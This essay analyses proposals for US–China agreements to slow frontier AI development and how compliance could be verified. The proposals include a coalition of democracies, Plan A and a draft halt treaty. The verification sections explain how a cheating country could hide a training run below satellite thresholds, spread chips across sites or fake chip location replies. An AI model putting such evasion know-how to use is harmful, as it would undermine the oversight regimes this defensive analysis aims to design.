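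The third approach starts from a different fear, that of falling behind a rival. Amodei writes that a country facing a rival three years ahead in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He wants a coalition of democracies that share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, share AI's economic benefits and defend each other. The coalition would grow by making membership attractive and exclusion a disadvantage until, ideally, the whole world had joined.

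This approach has a practical advantage over both treaties because America and its allies can pursue it without Beijing's consent and have already begun. Amodei credits export controls with much of America's lead. But smugglers evade the controls and have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, according to Scher and colleagues.

Export controls slow China but not the leading companies. An American company that feared only Chinese competition could use the extra lead for safety work, but a company that is nearly tied with Google can't. The coalition therefore also needs limits on how fast its own companies develop AI, which Amodei's June essay didn't include.

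China is also unlikely to see the coalition as an offer. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties, so joining would require the Communist Party to change how it governs. Amodei's narrower agreements, such as a joint ban on using AI to make biological weapons, require much less, and China could sign them while remaining a rival.

Export controls could still help bring about a larger deal by preserving America's lead. The AI Futures Project expects China to accept Plan A because China is behind and would welcome an enforced tie, so an agreement would be harder to reach if America lost its lead. But the lead helps secure a deal only if America is willing to give it up in exchange.

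### What each side would gain and lose

America's best reason to sign an agreement is that it can't otherwise slow its own companies for long without falling behind. But it is winning, which is its best reason to refuse, and signing would also mean letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres. The AI Futures Project expects the leading AI companies to oppose Plan A strongly and to find arguments that it is bad for the country.

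A slowdown would give China time to catch up, and China would no longer have to fear that the United States might suddenly become far stronger. But a freeze at the wrong moment could leave China permanently in second place, and its government worries about foreign inspectors at least as much as the US government does.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that American and Chinese interests are incompatible here. Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment.

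An invented example shows when he would be right. America and China each value winning the race at 1, losing it at 0.2 and a catastrophe at 0, and America has an 80 percent chance of winning. Racing carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, and a joint slowdown carries 15 percent. A slowdown that ends safely is worth 0.7 to each country if China has caught up, 0.9 to America and 0.3 to China if America has kept its whole lead, and 0.8 to America and 0.5 to China if China has partly caught up. Multiplying by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives these values.

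| | Race | China catches up | China catches up partway | America keeps its lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| China | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

America and China each reject the deal that the other likes best, as Friedman predicts, but both prefer the compromise to racing. If both thought that racing carried a 35 percent risk, racing would be worth only 0.55 to America and 0.23 to China, and either country would accept any of the three deals. So the clash of interests matters most when governments think the danger is moderate, and better evidence of danger would do more than cleverer terms to make a treaty possible.

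Chinese scholars writing about AI mostly ask for something smaller than a slowdown. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls AI safety one of the few areas where China and the United States can still cooperate. She fears that one government could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. She wants the two governments to set up channels for reporting incidents, discuss testing together, and take steps to build confidence about military AI. She also wants Washington to stop treating China purely as a rival.

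Her colleague Sun Chenghao counts loss of control over advanced AI among the risks that neither country can handle alone. He thinks secrecy, distrust and the difficulty of verification will prevent much openness for now on anything close to nuclear weapons. He would therefore start with less sensitive subjects and let scholars and retired officers explore the rest.

The researchers at Fudan University are more sceptical. They write that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily, and that AI would pass through several generations while diplomats were still negotiating a pause. They also cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic sent six engineers to help America's National Security Agency use its model and design offensive hacking operations. A Chinese official who had read that report would have good reason to wonder whether the safety Anthropic talks about includes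 China's.

None of these scholars speaks for the Chinese government, but their writing suggests that Beijing would find it easier to agree on incident reporting than on a limit on AI capabilities.

### Can anyone hold a great power to its promise?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet policy, argued against a global pause in *Telecommunications Policy*, and the Internet Governance Project (IGP), which he helped to found, repeated his case after Anthropic's June essay. He argued that America, China, Israel, Russia, India and the European Union wouldn't trust one another enough to stop, or want to show their best technology to foreign inspectors. Each would be tempted to cheat, and the others couldn't force a large country to comply even if they caught it. The IGP also draws a lesson from its own attempt to create a neutral body to identify the culprits behind cyberattacks (IGP, 2026). Its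 members knew what such a body should do, but couldn't get rival states to commit to one.

States have given up military advantages before, when their rivals did the same. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, America and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The START treaty of 1991 required America and the Soviet Union to remove more than 4,000 nuclear warheads from service. Those governments could count ships and missiles, and they knew roughly what each was worth in a war. Nobody knows what a six-month lead in AI is worth, so a government that has one may keep it out of caution.

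Kokotajlo points out that a country's own AI might turn on it, whereas its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to. Many leaders don't believe this about AI, but those who do should find a treaty more attractive, because part of what they would give up by stopping is a danger to their own country.

Mueller's point about punishment is stronger, and the Scher draft doesn't really answer it. Because the council acts only by agreement, America or China could veto an inspection of its own data centres or a finding that it had cheated. Each could still monitor the other with spies and satellites, but the only penalties left would be those that one country imposes by itself. The draft asks members not to treat a justified strike on a data centre as an act of aggression, but it is hard to imagine either nuclear power accepting a strike on its own data centres because of that clause.

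A treaty between great powers can work without formal punishment if countries expect to lose more than they gain by cheating. When a country is caught, its rival stops holding back, and in Gan's model of two countries this deters cheating when the chance of being caught is about one in three. Plan A's data centres in Canada and Mongolia would add to what a cheating country loses. Both arrangements depend on catching the cheating early, before the country has an AI so powerful that its rival's response no longer matters to it.

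Smaller countries are easier to deal with because America, China and their close partners control nearly all production of advanced chips, and could refuse to supply any country that stayed outside the treaty. Mueller's objection about enforcement therefore applies to two countries, or perhaps a few more, and those countries have the most to lose if the treaty fails.

### Surveillance and the abuse of power

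Mueller also argued that a pause that worked would require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. IGP fears that governments will treat AI as a weapon, as America did with encryption, which it tried for decades to keep from civilians.

At first, the Scher draft would be much less intrusive than that. Very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, so inspectors would visit data centres, not home computers. But if algorithms kept improving, the limit would have to fall until it covered ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable.

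Their ban on research is meant to prevent this, but it shifts the surveillance from machines to people. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. The draft estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so governments would be watching far fewer people than Mueller suggests. But the intrusion on those people would be severe, and a government could use the same powers against a scientist it disliked for other reasons.

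Plan A needs less of this because it lets research continue in the open. It also has a planned end, partly because stopping algorithms and chips from improving for many decades might take measures that Astral Codex Ten calls "authoritarian-seeming". The planned end is an advantage over a long halt, as long as the plan ends because AI has become safe and not because the treaty has collapsed.

A central authority could also abuse its position. In the Scher draft, the head of the technical body could act alone to lower the limits on training or widen the ban on research for 30 days. After that, the change would need approval from both America and China. These vetoes protect the two great powers from the authority and from each other, but they don't protect Brazil or India, which would have to accept the rules or lose access to AI chips. The draft comes close to creating the kind of "G2" that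 Sun rejects, in which America and China govern AI between them.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative concentrates power even more. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. The reply works if superintelligence is near. Someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting new surveillance powers now in return for protection against a distant danger. That person's best safeguard is to begin with the draft's early stages, which require governments to share information but give nobody the power to stop anything.

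### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

America and China have been talking about AI, on and off, since officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people should always control nuclear weapons. Xi and Donald Trump met three times in 2026. They agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue on AI between their governments but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

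At the White House in late September, Xi urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted new restrictions (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to create a channel, but Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) reports only that they would continue the dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. Either outcome is close to what Xiao had asked for in June.

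The American and Chinese leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" at their third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). America had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements after the talks, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

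The two countries have done part of the first stage of the gradual start that Scher and colleagues sketch, and have begun the second. The most useful step still missing is advance notice of large training runs.

Other governments have tried to act without them. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings of serious incidents. America, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight.

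On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which nations would agree that people must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses as the compact's subjects.

| Initiative | Does it bind anyone? | Does it limit the pace of AI? |
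|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese dialogue and incident channel | No | No |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | No, and there is no published text | No |
| Paris Call | No, it is a declaration | No, it has no deadlines or common risk limits |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet, it is only a proposal | Not among its announced subjects |
| UN framework | Not yet, countries still have to write it | Undecided |

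The Manchester Compact has one advantage over the Paris Call because Burnham plans to pursue it during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both America and China. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block the compact or weaken it. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter. If the talks are slow, they could delay rules that Britain could have made by itself.

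## Checking that others have really slowed down

A company or country that slows down wants to know whether its rivals have done the same. Embedded evaluators could help American companies check on each other, but America and China haven't agreed to admit each other's inspectors.

Verification means gathering enough evidence to justify confidence that others are keeping an agreement. This is harder than detecting a violation, which can take just one photograph of a secret data centre. Inspectors have to account for everything a country could use to cheat, because no photograph can prove that it has no secret data centres.

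According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm that a country uses its declared chips only as it says, and that it has no large hidden stock of chips. If the agreement also bans some research, inspectors have to find out what researchers are doing, because much of their work needs very few chips.

Some rules are easier to check than others. A United Nations brief (2025) lists claims that countries might want to confirm, from how much computing power a model used to the results of its safety tests. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that tests can't yet establish many important facts about a model, even when run on perfectly secure hardware. Inspectors could therefore confirm that a country had kept to a cap on computing power long before they could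 confirm that its models were safe.

### Where the chips are

The simplest method is for each country to declare its AI chips and let foreign inspectors count them. The inspectors would also install cameras so nobody could move the chips unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think countries could start immediately, because this needs permission but no new technology. Later, servers in known places could estimate a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. But anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies a chip could fake its replies.

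Inspectors can count only the chips they know about. In *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, Allen described smugglers who learned of a visit in advance and deceived the inspectors. Surprise visits would help, if countries allowed them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever used this power.

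*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects figures on how many chips outsiders can already find. Of the world's approximately 20.2 million advanced AI chips, researchers at Epoch AI traced 78 percent to an owner and located the buildings that house 15 percent. They looked only for large sites and relied mainly on public sources, so governments with access to sales records could do better. Satellite pictures reveal data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. They reliably show sites that use more than about 10 megawatts (enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips) but may miss smaller ones.

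New chips are much easier to track. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre, and governments could shut any factory whose owner wouldn't cooperate. The remaining problem would be chips that a country had hidden before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as dangerous models came to need less computing, the search for these hidden chips would be the first part of the system to fail.

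### How many chips a secret training run needs

Suppose a country wants to train a model in secret, using 10²⁶ operations in six months. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a typical training run gets about 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Six months is about 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, so each chip completes about 6.3 × 10²¹ operations. The country would therefore need about 16,000 chips, which would use around 16 megawatts. Satellites would probably spot them if they were all in one place.

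Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for the same training run. The draft treaty for a long halt assumes that this requirement falls to a third of its previous level every year.

| Years of better algorithms | Chips needed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 | 16 megawatts |
| 1 | 5,300 | 5 megawatts |
| 2 | 1,800 | 2 megawatts |
| 3 | 590 | 0.6 megawatts |
| 4 | 200 | 0.2 megawatts |

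The site falls below 10 megawatts after only about five months. A cheat could also take a year over the run, which would halve the number of chips needed, or spread the chips over several buildings. Scher and Thiergart therefore want inspectors to track chips rather than look for suspicious buildings.

Using ordinary phones and computers instead would be much less practical. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run over scattered sites reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. It also cites Plan A's estimate that training a frontier model this way would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which is more than any government could take over in secret.

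A hidden training run of 10²⁶ operations would break a strict limit, but it wouldn't necessarily put a country ahead. According to Epoch AI, the first known model trained with more computation than that was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch expects there to be around 30 by the start of 2027.

### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers with an old one. Power meters give a rough answer. They measure how hard the chips are working, so if the declared work accounts for only half of the electricity, inspectors can tell that the declaration is incomplete. Meters are much worse at distinguishing one kind of work from another, especially if the operator is trying to disguise the work.

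Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by restricting the network. Chips that train a model together usually exchange updates to its weights constantly, while chips that serve customers mostly send text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and slow ones to the outside. A full update to a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take more than a day to send at 10 megabytes a second. Some newer training methods might get around this limit because they send smaller updates much less often, but nobody knows how well they would work for a frontier model.

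Monitoring devices could report on the work that chips are doing. Security features inside the chips would reveal the most, but a country would have to trust whoever made them, and insecure chips might need replacing. Engineers could instead fit existing data centres with network taps, which copy the traffic between chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines taps with spot checks.

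1. The tap records what goes into and out of a group of chips, and the operator commits to a record of their work that it can't change later.
2. Inspectors choose pieces of the record at random.
3. A computer with no outside connection runs those pieces again and compares the results.

Even rare checks can catch large-scale cheating. If inspectors re-run one task in a thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of catching a cheater who falsifies 1,000 tasks and a 99 percent chance of catching one who falsifies 5,000. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a country that wants to cheat without losing the agreement must avoid detection every time, so it is far easier to guard against than an open attacker.

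A failed check may be hard to interpret, because a faulty chip or a software error could cause one, and a cheat could falsely blame either. A successful check proves only that the chips ran the declared program, so somebody still has to decide whether that program is allowed. The computer that re-runs the work may also handle trade secrets and customers' data, so the company will want to be sure that nothing leaks.

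### What people know

People can report things that machines can't measure, such as a secret project's purpose. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects from their tips, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, and asylum for the whistleblower's family. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as they can interview staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both methods fail if the few people who know about a project are loyal to it or afraid of their government.

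National intelligence agencies can monitor another country without its permission by intercepting messages, following payments for chips and recruiting informants. But an accusation based on secret evidence is hard for anyone else to check, and the accuser may not want to reveal how it got the evidence.

| Method | What it checks | Could countries use it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and inspections | Where chips are | Yes, if they admit inspectors |
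| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Yes |
| Security features in chips | What each chip is running | Only in part, and a government might defeat them |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether declarations match the work | Not reliably |
| Re-running samples of work | Whether the declared work is real | Not at scale |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything that staff know | Yes |
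| National intelligence | Anything that agencies can discover | Yes |

People disagree about how long the missing devices would take to build. Astral Codex Ten says one to two years. nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unsettled engineering questions, including whether factories could make enough taps that handle so much traffic, and calls for demonstrations. Two years therefore looks optimistic for equipment that has to withstand a hostile government, though a simple version could be ready sooner.

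Governments can start work on verification without a treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that research now could reduce the cost and security risk of later agreements. The American think tank IFP wants government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre together, and wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring computing in other countries without those countries' help.

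### Research is harder to see than hardware

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods governments could use to enforce a ban on research into better algorithms, like the ban in the draft treaty.

A slowdown is hard to verify mainly because experiments need so little equipment. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work on fewer than eight H100 chips. That is below the draft treaty's limit of 16 for undeclared chips, so its inspectors would not have seen the work. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

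Researchers who broke the ban would still struggle to make fast progress. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need to test them on more chips, which inspectors are more likely to notice. Probably only tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and most of them would obey a law. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level.

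Inspectors have more options with organisations they already know about. An AI system could read a company's code and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors wouldn't see the company's secrets. Auditors could work permanently at the company, as inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Several employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that no banned research was under way, which would be cheap but wouldn't stop a determined cheat. Testers could also watch for model improvements that the company's declared work doesn't explain.

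One of the more promising ideas is to review every large declared training run for methods nobody has seen before. A secret laboratory could discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would need many more chips to get the full benefit. If it used declared chips, the review could expose the algorithm. The review would not catch a country that used a large hidden data centre instead.

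Checking that others have slowed down gets harder as AI takes over research. A secret project today needs skilled people as well as chips, and any of those people might reveal it. Once AI systems can do the work, the project needs only chips, and inspectors lose their best sources. Governments that want to restrict research therefore have a reason to reach an agreement before then.

### Why an agreement can run out of time

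In Gan's model of two countries, the threat of a renewed race deters cheating, but less effectively as a pause goes on. The leader is six months ahead of the follower. Both stop improving their AI but continue their safety research. At each review, they decide whether to pay for monitoring, and then each either keeps its promise or advances in secret.

Whether inspectors catch the follower in time depends on its catch-up time, the time it would need to reach the level where the leader stopped. This is initially 12 months, twice the follower's lag, because 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas.

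The time a follower would need to catch up then shrinks during the pause, even though nobody is cheating and the gap between the two countries' AI stays the same. In the model, computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating after two years has 16 times as much computing power as it had when the pause began, which makes its research about four times as fast.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
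|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0 to each country, so by month 24 both would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

Two conditions determine when this happens. The first is that monitoring must deter cheating. If inspectors make an average of m findings a month and have w months to catch a cheat, they miss the cheat with probability e^(−mw). The average payoff from cheating is then 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw). When mw is at least 0.383, this is no more than the payoff from cooperating, which is 2.5 before monitoring costs.

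Monitoring that produces m findings a month also lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by this limit gives 6.89 months, the shortest catch-up time at which the agreement works. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9.

Even the most monitoring both countries would pay for at the start would miss a cheating follower about half the time. To reduce the miss rate to 5 percent, they would need about four and a half times as much monitoring.

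### What would lengthen the agreement

Gan varies the example to find out which terms and assumptions matter.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never works |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs one month to restart its programme | 14.8 |
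| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader and doesn't need its ideas | It never works |

Negotiators could therefore make an agreement last longer by developing cheaper monitoring or slowing the growth of computing power. Shared safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, so both countries lose more if they stop cooperating. They could also keep teams ready to restart quickly, though this would make cheating easier.

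Among the inputs that Gan varies one at a time, the price of monitoring and the growth of computing affect the limit most. Nobody knows what monitoring would cost, and governments could change how fast computing grows. The time AI takes to advance from automating programming to surpassing human experts hardly matters. Doubling it from 18 months to 36 moves the limit only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

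The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is valuable in itself. If all that matters is being first to build AI better than top human experts in every field, the follower gains nothing by cheating in the main example. Even if it cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36-month pause, the leader still builds such AI first, in month 39.6.

Greater danger can make the agreement harder to enforce. If racing carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart the race, and the follower knows this. In that scenario, the threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

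This is a problem for Plan A, which includes a five-year pause. Because countries would publish their research, they would become more evenly matched, and a country that cheated could take the lead at once. Between countries with equal AI and computing power, the agreement works until month 12.4 if a cheat needs 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, and never works if a cheat needs only six. However, open research should make monitoring cheaper, and placing data centres on each other's borders, as the plan proposes, would reduce the reward for cheating.

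### Testing Plan A's estimates

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the AI Futures Project estimates that about 99 percent of the computing relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Astral Codex Ten writes that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips.

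The missing 1.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000, enough for 19 secret runs of 10²⁶ operations at the same time. This level of coverage couldn't enforce the strict limits of a long halt. It suits Plan A better, because the declared data centres would keep growing and the hidden chips would fall further behind.

Chip smuggling gives some idea of how realistic 98.5 percent is. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). If this count is comparable with the count of the world's chips, the central estimate is about 3 percent of the total, twice the share that Plan A's inspectors would miss. But the smugglers were hiding these chips from America, not from the Chinese government, which could find and declare many of them if it wanted an agreement.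 The 98.5 percent figure therefore seems plausible for a country that cooperates, and optimistic for one that spent the previous year hiding chips.

Finding most of the chips would also give the other side more time. Gan assumes that a cheating follower continues its whole normal programme in secret, which it would struggle to do with inspectors in its main data centres. Epoch AI's figures imply that China has computing power equal to about 2 million H100s, so 300,000 hidden chips would be about 15 percent of its total. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so those chips would support research at about 39 percent of the normal speed. Under Gan's simpler formula, which assumes constant speeds, the catch-up time at the start would be about 18 months instead of 12.

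The estimated cost looks affordable. One percent of the $895 billion that Anthropic has reportedly committed to compute would be about $9 billion, and its rivals would have to pay too. But equipment is probably the smaller part of the burden. Some chips would have to re-run work instead of generating revenue, restricted networks would rule out some legitimate uses, and companies could lose secrets to foreign competitors.

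### Comparison with the missile treaty of 1987

America and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared how many it had and where they were, inspectors checked the declarations, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and later 10.

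Inspectors also spent 13 years at the gates of one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk in Russia, was still making a permitted long-range missile, and one of its stages looked much like part of a banned missile. American inspectors could measure what left the factory and X-ray some of the containers.

Inspectors could watch the gates of chip factories in much the same way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) lists other similarities, such as the need to protect secrets and to count equipment that has both civilian and military uses. It also says that governments are less willing to accept expensive inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they are less concerned about AI's dangers, though this could change.

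An AI slowdown would be harder to check than the INF Treaty. The treaty banned a whole class of weapon, so a single missile in the wrong place was a violation. A slowdown would leave millions of chips in legal use, and inspectors would have to find out what each large group of them was doing. A country also has to test a new missile in flight, where others can track it, while a training run takes place inside a building. And people can copy a stolen or hidden model, because it is just a file.

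The treaty's end is the most worrying part of the comparison. The inspections stopped in 2001, as planned. In 2014, America publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The two countries argued for five more years before America withdrew, whereas Gan's follower would need a year at most.
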